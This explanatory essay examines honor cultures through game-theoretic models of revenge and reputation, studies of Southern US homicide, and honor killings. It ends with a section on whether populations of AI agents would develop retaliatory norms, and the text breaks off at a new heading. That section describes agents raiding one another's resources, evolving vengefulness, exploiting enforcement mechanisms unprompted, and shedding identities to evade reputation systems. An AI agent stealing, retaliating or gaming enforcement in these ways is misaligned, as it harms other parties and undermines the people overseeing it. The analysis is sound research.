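Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and the same two people rarely meet twice. Each can contribute to a joint project, hold back, or refuse to take part. Each contribution produces *R*, which the pair splits equally, so with *R* at 1.5, each person gets 0.75. Making a contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by between 0.75 and 1.5, depending on the person.

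The single meeting is a prisoner's dilemma for someone who gives up 1 to contribute. If both partners are like this and both contribute, each gains 0.5. If only one contributes, that partner loses 0.25 and the other gains 0.75. Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. After the project, either partner can give up something more to harm the other.

Under image scoring, the group remembers who contributed and who held back. People in good standing contribute when they meet one another and refuse to deal with anyone in bad standing. Refusing takes some effort but does not damage the refuser's reputation. Nobody punishes, because the group does not record punishment.

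A person will contribute as long as the immediate loss is no greater than the value of staying in good standing. If 80% of the group contribute and people value the next meeting at 0.9 of the present one, good standing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.54, to someone who is just willing to contribute. That person will give up at most 0.75 + 0.54, or 1.29. The arrangement holds if 80% of the group can contribute by giving up 1.29 or less. If fewer can, good standing is worth less, some people stop contributing, and cooperation shrinks to a lower level or collapses.

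In a culture of honor, the group instead remembers who punished a cheat and who let the matter pass. Even people who would otherwise behave well cheat those known to let things pass. If punishment does damage of 0.5, a person who meets a known punisher contributes if that means giving up no more than 1.25. Someone who fails to punish can expect to be cheated from then on. If three-quarters of the group would respond to the threat, and the next meeting again counts for 0.9 of the present one, it is worth giving up as much as 1.56 to do that damage of 0.5.

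Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning that no one does better by being the only one to depart from the custom. In a third equilibrium, everyone cheats and nobody retaliates. All three exist without any authority, so we can't predict which one a society will have just from knowing that it lacks police.

### Which arrangement a group can sustain

Fouka and Schläpfer find that neither revenge nor image scoring always produces more cooperation. With their illustrative values, revenge produces more when the next meeting counts for relatively little. If it counts for 0.75 times as much as the present one, revenge leads to cooperation in about 47% of meetings and image scoring in 3%. At 0.95, the figures are about 64% and 82%. Revenge also does better when few people find it easy to contribute.

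Fouka and Schläpfer connect this result with herders, who live far apart and rarely meet. They argue that rare meetings should make the future count for more, and in one passage they write that such patience favors revenge. The formulas instead imply that patience works against revenge. But a long wait until the next meeting should make that meeting count for less, so sparse settlement could still favor revenge, though not for the reason they give.

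Schläpfer found that in a population of cheats, cooperation is likely to arise first with the help of a reputation for punishing. This might explain why vengeance was so common in societies without courts. It also narrows the objection about avoidance, because avoiding cheats may work well once most people cooperate but still be hard to establish.

Not every way of recording good behavior works. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examines 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for how to act and a rule for judging others. The simplest form of image scoring gives a bad mark to anyone who fails to cooperate, even with a known cheat. This rule can keep out people who always cheat, but other strategies can displace it. Fouka and Schläpfer avoid this problem by letting people refuse to cooperate with a cheat without damaging their own reputation.

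Only 1,024 of the combinations were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with others in good standing and refuse to cooperate with those who are not, and the group approves of exactly the conduct its own rule requires. The most robust versions also let people regain good standing by cooperating, whereas lost honor is harder to regain.

The model by Peña and colleagues assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Scattered herders might learn of a theft late or hear conflicting stories about it, which would weaken both avoidance and a reputation for revenge. The difficulty of spreading news therefore does not by itself make revenge the natural choice for herders.

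People keep many agreements without a state to enforce them. *Contract Enforcement in a Stateless Economy*, a field study of betting debts, found that bettors repaid over 70% of their obligations in full and another 17% in part. Weak enforcement therefore need not lead to widespread cheating. The paper describes the repayment as consistent with several informal mechanisms, including reputation and honor, so it does not show whether creditors relied on avoiding defaulters or on frightening them.

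### When honor meets image scoring

In her account for Broadstreet, Fouka says she likes to explain the two arrangements by comparing Greece, her country of origin, with Switzerland, Schläpfer's. She writes that Greeks may go a long way to show that nobody can take advantage of them, even if they sometimes break rules themselves, while the Swiss tend to follow rules and avoid people who don't. She adds that neither country is an extreme case.

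In the model, members of two groups can cooperate with each other if both groups use the same kind of reputation. People in image-scoring groups cooperate with outsiders to keep a good name in their own group. In honor groups, people want their own group to see them punish cheats, so outsiders expect to be punished if they cheat.

When one group uses image scoring and the other relies on honor, cooperation between them is half of what it would be between two honor groups. Members of the image-scoring group gain no reputation by punishing, so members of the honor group have no punishment to fear from them. The honor group does not keep a record of cheating either, so all its members, even the ones who cooperate within their own group, cheat the outsiders. Some members of the image-scoring group still contribute because they fear punishment. If the image-scoring group can choose, it avoids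 the honor group altogether.

Gossip does not help. Someone from an honor group may learn that a stranger is trustworthy, but he still has no reason to treat the stranger well, because the stranger won't hit back.

Fouka and Schläpfer see this pattern in disputes between herders and farmers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Farmers often say a dispute began when herders' animals damaged their crops. They respond by building fences or cutting off access to water, and they retaliate in kind less often than herders do. Some have moved away. This looks like avoidance, but it could also reflect fear of better-armed opponents. A dry year can also start the same quarrel without any difference in how people judge one another.

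Like Schläpfer's football study, their statistical test uses folktales. It measures how often a people's tales involve revenge or punishment. Second-generation immigrants in Europe were more likely to say they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination if their parents' country and their own differed on this measure. As the model predicts, societies with fewer revenge tales discriminated against people from societies with more. Among ethnic groups, when the difference was one standard deviation larger, the probability of conflict between the government and a rebel group was a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Differences in herding did not account for this.

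These results concern differences in storytelling, which are only indirect evidence about the reputations in the model. A tale about a king or a god who punishes a thief could count toward the measure, even though it teaches people to fear authority. A people with few revenge tales does not necessarily practice image scoring. The discrimination results are easier to interpret because they have a direction, but a host society might also dislike immigrants from honor cultures for reasons unrelated to whether they cooperate.

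### How honor could keep the law weak

A feud is hard to police because both sides break the law. Fouka and Schläpfer argue, according to Broadstreet, that an authority punishes the avenger as well as the person who wronged him. This weakens the threat of revenge that kept order, so cheating may increase for a time. Policing does not cause this problem in an image-scoring society, where members only refuse to deal with cheats, which is legal. Police who punish cheats there give members one more reason to cooperate.

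The raid game shows why an honor society might turn down a law that another society would welcome. In a valley where everyone is an avenger, no one raids and owners lose nothing. Suppose a new authority acts on a quarter of raids and fines revenge heavily enough that the owners give it up. A raid is now worth 6.25 to the raider, and each owner loses an average of 7.5 per period. In a valley of yielders, where every owner loses 10, the same authority would reduce the loss to 7.5. An authority of any strength helps the yielders, but it leaves the avengers worse off until it acts on about two-thirds of raids, when raids stop altogether.

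Real honor societies are less peaceful than the first valley, and a place like Corsica would have had more to gain from courts. A government may also impose law without a society's consent. But if an authority can only grow gradually from weak to strong, an honor society has reason to resist it from the start. In Fouka and Schläpfer's model, societies that rely on retaliation adopt outside enforcement in fewer situations when they choose their own institutions.

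Another reason to expect honor to keep enforcement weak is that institutions themselves depend on cooperation. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) treats institutions as a form of cooperation and explains them by people's concern for their reputations. Someone has to judge cases fairly, pay for the court and give evidence. Under image scoring, people can earn a good reputation by doing these things, but they don't earn a reputation for toughness, and testifying against a neighbor may even look like a cowardly way to settle a dispute.

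Private punishment does not always keep the law out, however. Shasta County, California, has courts, but cattlemen there punished the owners of trespassing animals by driving the animals somewhere inconvenient, according to a study by Robert Ellickson that Broadstreet cites. Having to spend a day retrieving a cow teaches the owner a lesson without anyone being killed. An authority can easily tolerate this sort of retaliation, so the argument applies most clearly to revenge that the law has to treat as a crime.

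### Revenge and gossip in 128 societies

Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026), asks why societies without strong courts rely on different ways of enforcing cooperation. The model starts with one person deciding whether to trust another. A partner who is honest receives a reward *r*, and one who cheats takes a larger payoff of 1. The person who was cheated can tell others, retaliate, or both.

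The smallest reward that keeps a partner honest depends on how many people hear about cheating. Suppose there is no threat of revenge and people value the next period 0.9 times as much as the present one. If nobody hears, the reward must be 1, and trusting is not worthwhile. If a fifth of the population hears, 0.36 is enough, because a cheater loses many future partners. Adding the threat of a revenge that takes 0.3 from the cheater reduces this further, to 0.25. Gossip and revenge therefore partly substitute for each other.

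In this model, people retaliate only if they hold honor beliefs, that is, if they treat a failure to retaliate as a sign of bad character. A victim who lets the matter pass then looks like someone others can cheat. If people instead think that only a person's own wrongdoing reflects on him, they gain nothing by retaliating, so they don't retaliate. There is no authority in either case, so the difference comes from how people interpret a victim's behavior.

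Otto also predicts that patience and weak reciprocity favor revenge. Patient people have more to gain from keeping an honorable name, and people who depend heavily on rewarding one another have less to protect by fighting. He tested the predictions on ethnographic records of 128 preindustrial societies. A society counted as vengeful only if revenge was risky or laborious for the avenger, socially acceptable, and a response to a broad range of offenses. This definition is closer to a culture of honor than blood revenge for murder alone. The table shows how much the probability that a society had each practice changes, in percentage points, with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait.

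| Trait | Revenge | Punishment through reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Honor beliefs | +18 to +20 | – |
| Moral rules that apply equally to outsiders | – | −16 to −18 |
| Long-term orientation | +20 to +23 | −16 to −19 |
| Reciprocity between partners | −20 to −24 | +21 to +26 |

The link between honor beliefs and revenge hardly changed when Otto controlled for whether a society had specialized judges, how it got its food and its kinship system. Missing courts alone therefore do not explain which societies take revenge. But he measured honor beliefs by how much a people's folktales are about revenge, aggression and anger, compared with forgiveness and mercy, so a link with practicing revenge is unsurprising. The results for patience and reciprocity are more informative because those traits are less similar to revenge.

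Otto's findings also differ from Fouka and Schläpfer's model on patience. In the model, patience improves cooperation under both arrangements but helps image scoring more. Otto finds that revenge is more common in long-term-oriented societies and punishment through reputation is less common. The two models cover different questions, since Otto considers how much effort people put into gossip and revenge, and patient people may need little gossip to stay honest. The data still make it harder to argue that honor suits people who think little about the future.

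Fouka and Schläpfer also assume that a group can keep only one kind of record, but most real villages probably gossip about both who cheats and who backs down. In Otto's data, societies with revenge were if anything more likely to punish through reputation as well, although the association was weak and often not statistically significant.

### Which reading fits best

The evidence fits weak enforcement as a condition better than as a cause. Honor norms are of little use where raiding is already unprofitable, and revenge has become rarer as states have extended their reach, a claim Broadstreet supports with the economist Pauline Grosjean's work on institutions. But people without an effective authority can also protect one another by shunning cheats, and Otto's societies differed in their use of revenge even after he controlled for the presence of judges. Defenders of the causal claim can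 point out that Otto takes honor beliefs as given. Generations without protection might have produced those beliefs, and a snapshot of 128 societies cannot rule that out.

The idea that honor keeps the law weak is supported mainly by theory. Fouka and Schläpfer's statistical tests concern discrimination and conflict, which don't show how readily a people adopts courts. A better test would compare how soon courts were accepted in societies with similar wealth and similar neighbors but different revenge norms. If the argument is right, societies with strong revenge norms should have accepted courts later, especially where the courts available to them were weak.

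## How long honor norms outlast their conditions

Nisbett and Cohen's fourth claim is that the first settlers' honor norms outlived the herding and weak law that produced them. The strong form of the claim is that people keep honor norms even when conditions change. The weaker form is that people keep them where they are still useful and slowly drop them elsewhere. Migration helps decide between the two, because settlers took the same norms to places with working courts and to places without them.

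The raid game gives a reason to expect honor norms to fade with some delay. If an authority becomes strong enough to stop all raiding, an avenger no longer needs his reputation to protect him, but he also has nobody to punish. He loses only *m*, his average loss from attacking the wrong man. Under the copying rule that De and colleagues describe, with *s* at 0.5 as before and each person comparing himself with one other per round, avengers fall from 80% of owners to 20% in four or five rounds if *m* is 3. The same fall takes about 55 rounds if *m* is 0.2, and if *m* is zero, nothing pushes the share down. When *m* is small, the norm can therefore persist long after a law has ended the theft that gave people a reason for it. Punishing the fights that still break out, over insults for example, should work faster.

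### Settlers in 1790 and killings after 2000

The most thorough test for the American South is the economist Pauline Grosjean's *A History of Violence: The Culture of Honor and Homicide in the US South* (2014), which studies Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers. The Scots-Irish were Protestants from Ulster whose families had come from the border between England and Scotland. More than 200,000 of them crossed to America between 1717 and 1775. Many found the land near the coast taken or too expensive and went inland on the Great Philadelphia Wagon Road, which led south beside the Appalachians to the Carolinas.

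The 1790 census is the only one before 1840 that shows where settlers came from. Grosjean used it to find the share of Scots and Scots-Irish in 147 counties and compared these shares with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007. Across all the counties, the share had no clear relationship with homicide once she controlled for income, education, inequality, race, slavery and state. In the Deep South, where the share averaged about 3%, one extra percentage point went with 25% more killings by white people, or 18% more when she compared only counties in the same state. Settlement explained about a tenth of the variation in white homicide among Deep South counties.

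German settlers are a useful comparison because they arrived at about the same time, left behind similar poverty and religious discrimination, and also went to the back country. The share of German settlers had no significant link with homicide in the South. Deep South counties with more Scots-Irish settlers did not have significantly more robbery or drunkenness, so the settlers do not seem to have left a legacy of general disorder. The extra killings were mostly between acquaintances, as one would expect of quarrels over honor. This last result is weak because it lost statistical significance when Grosjean compared counties within the same state.

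The most violent settlers might have chosen counties that would have become violent anyway. To address this, Grosjean used two instruments, variables that affected where the Scots-Irish settled but should have no other influence on homicide now. The first was a county's distance from Shallow Ford, where the wagon road crossed the Yadkin River. The ford is still undeveloped, and counties farther from it had smaller shares of Scots-Irish settlers. The second was the total number of Scots-Irish settlers. When she used only the part of the settlement pattern that the instruments predict, the link with homicide in the Deep South was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test.

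Distance from the ford is the better of the two instruments. A county that attracted violent people for some other reason would have had a larger number of them as well as a larger share, so the second instrument does little to remove the original suspicion. But distance could also reflect other ways the back country differed. Grosjean calculated that unmeasured factors would need to matter about three times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole link.

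Her result also rests on few places. Only 39 of the counties are in the Deep South, and none are in Tennessee, Kentucky or Georgia, where many southern herders lived. In an earlier version of the paper, she measured herding by the number of sheep and hogs per person in 1840. Across the whole sample, livestock had no significant link with homicide, alone or combined with Scots-Irish settlement. In the South alone, settlement had a stronger link with homicide where there were more animals. The evidence therefore ties modern killings more firmly to the people who settled a place than to the animals they kept there.

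### Where the settlers' norms survived

Grosjean attributes the difference between North and South to the quality of early government. She measured this by how long a county had existed by 1790, because sheriffs, courts and jails arrived only when a county was formally created. She also used the number of newspapers per 100,000 people in 1840, because newspapers make it easier to hold officials to account. The North had about ten newspapers per 100,000 people and the Deep South about three. The table shows how much higher the homicide rate was for each extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers.

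| County | All killings | Killings by white people |
|---|---|---|
| Average (created in 1734, 8.6 newspapers) | 18% higher | 15% higher |
| Newest, with the fewest newspapers (2.9) | 54% higher | 80% higher |
| Oldest (created in 1634), with the most newspapers (14.7) | Lower | Lower |

The bottom two rows are calculations for hypothetical counties at the extremes, so their direction matters more than the exact figures. Weak early government on its own had no significant link with homicide. Homicide was higher only in counties that had both Scots-Irish settlers and weak government. This suggests that honor is not simply a response to failing courts, because counties with poor courts and few Scots-Irish settlers should then be violent too.

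These results support persistence, because settlers who arrived before 1775 still affect homicide after 2000. They also count against the strong form of the claim. According to homicide records that Grosjean cites, the Scots-Irish made up less than 4% of the population of New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800 but 18% of those who committed homicide. They were equally violent in both places at the start of the nineteenth century. Two centuries later, their share of the early population predicted extra killings in the South but not in the North, where the settlers' descendants had given up whatever their ancestors brought.

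Grosjean has no instrumental variable for early government, and she asks readers to treat this part with caution. A county with many newspapers in 1840 may have differed from its neighbors in ways that income and literacy do not capture. Her data also omit most of the period between the two dates. If Roth is right that homicide was extremely rare in the mountain South in the early nineteenth century, the settlers' norms either had little effect on homicide for a time or were passed down less steadily than her comparison suggests.

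### Teaching children to fight back

The most obvious way for a norm to outlive its cause is for parents to teach it to their children. In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, southerners were more likely than northerners to want a bullied child to fight back. A boy who learns this at eight may act on it at forty, even if he has never owned livestock. Teaching by parents also fits the finding by Larsen and colleagues that Americans born in dangerous states remain more likely to die by homicide after they move away.

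Grosjean looked for evidence of family teaching among people who reported Scots-Irish ancestry. In 2000, an average county had 16 people claiming Scots-Irish ancestry for each Scots-Irish settler of 1790, compared with eight for each German settler and two for each English one. In southern states, but not elsewhere, counties with more people of Scots-Irish ancestry had more homicide. The link was also stronger where early government had been weak, but this pattern was not reliable when she compared counties within a state.

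She found matching attitudes in a national survey. Deep South residents of Scots-Irish ancestry were six percentage points more likely to have a gun at home, a quarter more than the average person. They also had less confidence in the federal government and the Supreme Court. People of Scots-Irish ancestry elsewhere showed no consistent pattern, and neither did people of German ancestry. Owning a gun and distrusting federal institutions suit people who expect to protect themselves, but they are not the same as believing that a man must answer an insult.

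If parents only copied their own parents, the norm should have lasted in the North too. Grosjean therefore prefers models in which parents teach what they think will serve their children. A mother in a county with a reliable sheriff has less reason to praise her son for hitting back, and more reason to fear that he will go to prison. Parents can be slow to notice that the sheriff has become reliable, which would explain why the norm takes generations to fade.

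### What neighbors expect

A norm can also last because people misjudge what others think of it. Suppose every man in a town privately thinks it foolish to fight over an insult but believes that the others would despise him for walking away. Each man fights when insulted, and because the others see him fight but don't see his doubts, every fight strengthens the mistaken belief.

The Michigan hallway experiments partly fit this mechanism. Insulted southerners expected a witness to think them less manly, though their opinion of themselves did not change. This shows that they cared what other people thought. To show that they overestimated support for the norm, researchers would also need to know how much other people actually supported it.

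The norm can survive without a mistake, however. Aksoy and Szekely built a model of honor killing in which families shun any family that fails to punish a daughter accused of breaking sexual rules, and any family that refuses to join in the shunning. Suppose that killing her lowers a family's payoff by 20 and that being shunned lowers it by 3 in every later period. If each period has a 90% chance of leading to another, the family expects to lose 27 by refusing, so it kills her. At 80%, it expects to lose 12, so it refuses. In a village where people expect to live side by side for life, families may all want the custom to end and still enforce it.

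Aksoy and Szekely describe a Jordanian woman called Basma, who left her husband and married another man. Neighbors ostracized her family for six years, considered her eight sisters unmarriageable and taunted her five brothers. Then her 16-year-old brother killed her, and an 18-year-old sister said the family could now hold up its head. Pathan tribesmen put similar pressure on men who break their code of revenge.

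Thrasher and Handfield add that costly signals can continue after they have stopped informing anyone. In the earlier marriage example, punishing the accused woman lowered a family's payoff by 0.8, so only a family that expected no further scandal did it. If a lenient law reduces that loss to 0.5, a family that expects more scandals will punish too, because a marriage is worth 0.6 to it, and prospective in-laws can no longer tell the two kinds of family apart. Neither kind can safely stop, because a family that stopped alone would look like the worst match in the village. If all the families stopped together, each would avoid the 0.5 loss, and in-laws would know as much as they do when everyone punishes.

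### Employers, newspapers and lenient laws

Institutions can keep a norm going by showing sympathy to people who follow it. In the 1990s, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from a supposed job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honor (*Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*). Southern and western companies were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding and cooperation. Nisbett and Cohen also sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to someone's family and had them write the story. Southern and western papers treated the attacker more sympathetically than northern papers did.

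A southern employer who writes a friendly letter might not offer the man a job, so the first experiment may overstate how much employers there would do for him. The newspaper experiment is closer to ordinary work because editors already write up stabbings. Neither experiment can show that institutions cause the norm to last, because the people who answer letters and write stories in the South are mostly southerners who may share the norm themselves. Institutions could still slow its decline. In the copying example, forgiving employers keep *m* low, and with a low *m* avengers take 55 rounds to fade instead of five.

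Laws can have the same effect. Aksoy and Szekely measured support for honor killing on a scale from 0 to 3, and people in countries with lenient laws on such killings scored at least about half a point higher. Legislators may have written those laws because the public already approved, so the comparison does not show which came first. A change of law within one country gives better evidence of a law's effect.

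In March 2012, Turkey passed a law that gave threatened women shelter and set up special courts to act quickly. Honor killings in press reports dropped sharply soon afterward, while killings of men did not fall that year. The estimated reduction is 87%, but it is based on very little data. The statistical model gives each year its own baseline, so the estimate depends on comparing the first weeks of 2012 with the rest of that year, and honor killings are rare enough for a few cases to change the result.

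### Southerners who argue online

If southerners learned to answer insults as children, they should do so even where nobody can rob them. Kim and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, looked for this on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. They inferred users' locations from X profiles with the same usernames. They trained a language model to recognize personal attacks, which it did with 96% accuracy on a test set.

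Southerners and other Americans both made personal attacks in about 9% of the average user's posts, and both groups replied to about half of the attacks they received. But among users who replied, southerners attacked back 25.3% of the time and others 20.6%. Kim and Guerzhoy's statistical model put the odds of a southerner retaliating at about 1.2 times those of other Americans. This resembles the football result, in which players from revenge cultures retaliated for more fouls without committing more.

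The difference is small and rests on only 292 southerners who had replied to an attack. In a simple comparison of the two averages, chance could produce a gap this large as often as one time in ten, although chance looks much less likely in the researchers' model, which uses every reply. Two people can also share a username. Kim and Guerzhoy searched three other collections of online conversations and found too few attacks to test the idea again.

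The result, if it holds, is more interesting because Reddit users face such different conditions from herders. An insulted Reddit user has no property at stake and will probably never meet his opponent, though he may care about his reputation on the forum. A habit from childhood explains his reply at least as well as a calculation about deterrence. The study covers everyone who seems to live in the South, whatever their ancestry, so it cannot show whether the habit came from Scots-Irish settlers.

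### More killing while the norm weakens

The number of killings may be a poor guide to how much of the norm is left. In the raid game with recognition at 0.2, nobody fights when 45% of owners are avengers, because raiders who cannot tell the types apart don't raid and the others avoid avengers. If the share of avengers drops to 35%, the uncertain raiders start raiding, and 28% of owners fight each period. If it drops to 10%, only 8% of owners fight. A declining norm can therefore produce the most violence just after it becomes too weak to deter raiders.

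Aksoy and Szekely similarly argue that honor killings should be most common where support for the norm is intermediate. Women seldom defy the norm where nearly everyone supports it, because they expect punishment, and families do not punish where hardly anyone supports it. With intermediate support, a woman has a fair chance of escaping harm and may misjudge how her family or neighbors will react.

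They tested this in 78 Turkish provinces, using press reports of honor killings from 2009 to 2020. They measured support for the norm by the share of women in each province who told a survey that a husband may harm an unfaithful wife. Their model predicts about one honor killing every four or five years in a province where 40% agreed, one about every 28 years where 10% agreed, and one about every 80 years where 80% agreed. But newspapers may miss more killings in the most traditional provinces, which would also make killings look rarer where support is highest. The survey also dates from 2014, after some of the killings had already happened.

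The comparison covers provinces at one time, so it does not follow any province as its norms weaken. If provinces do move along the same curve, a province where support fell from 80% to 40% would see many more killings before it saw fewer. The German school survey gives reason to doubt that this extends to fights between men, since classes that mixed honor-minded and peaceable pupils were not more violent than others.

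The killings may also help the norm last. Aksoy and Szekely found that each earlier honor killing in a province slightly lowered the number expected in a later month, which they attribute to people becoming more careful. On this reading, a single killing reminds people that the norm is in force. However, the data would look much the same if killings, which are rare, had clustered by chance and then returned to their usual level.

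### What makes the norm fade, and how fast

Behavior can change faster than the norm behind it. Grosjean cites a study of diplomats at the United Nations, whose parking violations depended on their country of origin until the city enforced its rules. After that, origin no longer mattered. The diplomats had presumably not changed their views about parking. Similarly, a man who stops fighting because he fears arrest may still despise men who walk away from a fight.

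The custom of dueling disappeared as government grew. In *Going Postal*, Jensen and Ramey (2020) collected records of duels in nineteenth-century American states and used post offices as a measure of the federal government's reach. Duels were rarer where post offices were denser. This fits Grosjean's finding about early government but shares a weakness with it, since post offices also delivered newspapers and may have changed opinion as well as order. Allen and Reed's account of dueling suggests that the end of political patronage may also have contributed to the decline.

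Grosjean repeated her comparison of counties for nearly every year from 1980 to 2007 and found that the effect of Scots-Irish settlement on southern homicide shrank by about 3.4% a year, which would halve it every 20 years. Projecting this rate back to the start of the twentieth century gives an effect close to the one she found in a 1904 count of prisoners held for homicide.

Part of that decline may be unrelated to honor. Grosjean measured the effect in killings per 100,000 people, and the American homicide rate fell by about 2% a year over the same period. If killings linked to Scots-Irish settlement had fallen only as fast as other killings, her estimate would also have shrunk by about 2% a year. The remaining decline is about 1.4% a year, and at that rate the effect would halve in about 50 years.

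Differences between generations suggest a faster decline. In Grosjean's survey data, the distinctive attitudes of Deep South residents of Scots-Irish ancestry were about four times as strong among those born before 1953 as among those born later. The estimates for the younger group are imprecise, so the true ratio could be quite different. She attributes the decline to southern institutions catching up with northern ones.

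The surveys that Aksoy and Szekely used, mostly from countries with large Muslim populations, show no such difference. Young people there supported honor killing about as much as old people did, and women about as much as men. Support was much lower among better-educated people. Several of these countries still had lenient laws at the time, so the lack of a generation gap fits the idea that norms fade only when their conditions change. But a single round of surveys cannot follow people as they age, and it might miss a change that affected young and old alike.

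## Whether populations of AI agents would meet the same conditions

Nothing in the raid game requires the owner or the raider to be human. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act on its surroundings, can hold something of value, lose it to another agent and respond. The herding account therefore suggests an argument that AI agents without policing would come to resemble an honor culture. The argument has five premises:

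1. Agents hold things that other agents can take or spoil.
2. Nobody reliably undoes such wrongs or penalizes them.
3. Agents can recognize one another over time, so reputations can form.
4. Some process makes dispositions that bring higher payoffs more common.
5. No cheaper arrangement protects agents as well as a reputation for retaliating.

No one appears to have published the whole argument, but parts of it are in print. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition could leave the most influential AI agents with selfish tendencies, though he allowed that unprecedented global coordination might prevent this. Selfishness would suit agents to raiding, but an agent gives something up each time it retaliates, so his argument explains raiding better than retaliation.

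In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness in humans, and suggest that competitive training alongside other agents could do the same in AI systems. They also give a reason for doubt. Cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish cheats, but they call vengefulness "a crude instrument" for this because calibrated punishment would do less needless damage. Still, selection favors whatever does better than the alternatives present, even if it is crude, and human feuds are not well calibrated either.

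### What agents have to lose

Agents already handle accounts, computing time, shared files and money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes agents that buy data and computing power, hire other agents and manage funds for others. Some of these goods are as easy to steal as cattle. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post by NIST, the American standards agency, people often give agents long-lived keys to online services. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and many are left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

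Unlike a herder, the owner of digital goods may have a backup. Suppose a backup recovers 8 of the 10 units that a raider destroys. A yielder then loses 2 in a raid, and an unrecognized avenger loses 6. If raiders still gain as much as before, a rare avenger does better than a yielder only when the chance that raiders recognize it is above 0.67, compared with 0.29 without a backup. Backups cannot recover money that has left an account, computing time that a rival has used up or a secret that someone has read, so the comparison with herds holds best for those goods.

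### Who would step in

A victim needs to know who caused the damage before anyone can remedy it. NIST warns that when people share their logins with agents, nobody can reliably tell which of them acted. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agency's safety guidance leaves victims exposed.

The best objection to the idea that AI agents would face weak enforcement is that they have owners who are subject to the law, and they often operate on platforms that can ban them. Gatta and colleagues note that a platform can suspend accounts, keep transaction histories and demand verified business or payment details. Legal protections are less developed. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that people's protection against fraudulent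 purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. There is also law on delegation, but it developed around human representatives such as real estate agents.

Enforcement would therefore vary from place to place. Inside one company, an administrator can switch off an offending agent, so enforcement may be close to 1. Between strangers on an open network, it may be close to 0. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and then a later penalty can work only if it falls on whoever runs the agent. But the law would also penalize an avenger's owner if the avenger broke into another system to retaliate. As among herders, such penalties mean that a rare avenger needs more recognition to succeed.

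Developers could build enforcement into the places where agents interact, but agents may misuse it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain a competitive advantage, without being trained or prompted to do so. More robust mechanisms estimated each agent's reliability over time and raised the penalty for repeated misbehavior.

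### Disposable names and lasting records

AI agents have no equivalent of the faces by which villagers recognize one another. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization, tried to extend its list of identity risks to AI agents but decided that they needed a separate list. Agents have no fixed location, can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy in large numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that swarms of clones can evade reputation systems. The AI developer Anthropic describes agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to" in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

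The population model shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that recognition is 0.1 where agents change names freely and 0.7 where a public record follows each agent. The payoffs are the same as for the herders, and no authority intervenes.

| Average loss per period | Recognition 0.1 (disposable names) | Recognition 0.7 (lasting records) |
|---|---|---|
| Avenger, when avengers are rare | 12.6 | 4.2 |
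| Yielder, when avengers are rare | 10 | 10 |
| Avenger, when avengers exceed 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Yielder, when avengers exceed 40% | 1 | 7 |

With disposable names, a few avengers among many yielders do worse than the yielders and disappear. Avengers that started above 40% of the population would have a payoff advantage of only 1 per period, which they would lose if mistaken attacks reduced their payoff by more than that. Such mistakes could be common, since agents in one Anthropic test quickly assumed that others with clashing instructions were obstructing them on purpose.

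With lasting records, avengers can spread from a small number even if their mistakes lower their payoff by as much as 5.8 per period. Once they are common, they can persist even if their mistakes lower it by up to 7.

Agents might also be able to recognize one another without any record. Hammond and colleagues note that one agent could in theory read another's code, or run it in advance to see how it responds. A raider could then simulate a theft on a private copy of its target and attempt the real theft only if the copy yielded. Recognition would be close to 1, even for an agent that no one had met before. Hammond and colleagues add that this kind of transparency has no practical applications yet.

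### One record, two kinds of reputation

Making agents easier to identify without improving enforcement can favor avengers. Suppose the operators of an open network give every agent a lasting identity but still don't reverse wrongs. Recognition rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and avengers that were dying out begin to spread.

Moderate enforcement may not reverse this. If an authority undoes half of all raids, a rare avenger with recognition of 0.7 loses 2.7 per period and a yielder loses 5. If the authority also imposes the earlier fine of 12 for revenge, the avenger's loss rises to 4.5. That is still slightly less than the yielder's, but a few mistaken attacks would remove the advantage.

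Hammond and colleagues raise the same concern about identifiers that would let people build reputation systems for agents. They call reputation "dual-use" because an agent could become known for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself. They doubt this would often be a good strategy, since the agent would have to bear those losses and escape punishment.

The same records could instead support image scoring. Suppose a raider also earns 2 per period from trade with other agents, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before. Its future trade is then worth 18. If its partners recognize it as a thief and turn it away with probability 0.7, a raid gains it 10 but loses it an expected 12.6 in later trade, so it does not raid even an agent that yields. If the probability is 0.1, it loses only 1.8, so it raids.

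Better identification of agents can help avengers spread or make them unnecessary, depending on what the records contain and which agents keep lasting names. An avenger benefits when raiders recognize it, so it will keep its name even if changing names is easy, while a raider with a bad record will drop its name and start again. Where lasting identity is optional, avengers might therefore be easy to recognize while raiders remain anonymous, which favors revenge over avoidance.

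Agents can reduce this problem by distrusting newcomers. In the example above, if nobody deals with a new name for its first eight periods, a raider that starts again loses about 10.2 in trade, slightly more than it gained from the raid. But honest newcomers would face the same delay. The rule also fails against a raider that has kept several names in good standing, because it can ruin one and keep trading under the others.

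### What would select for avengers

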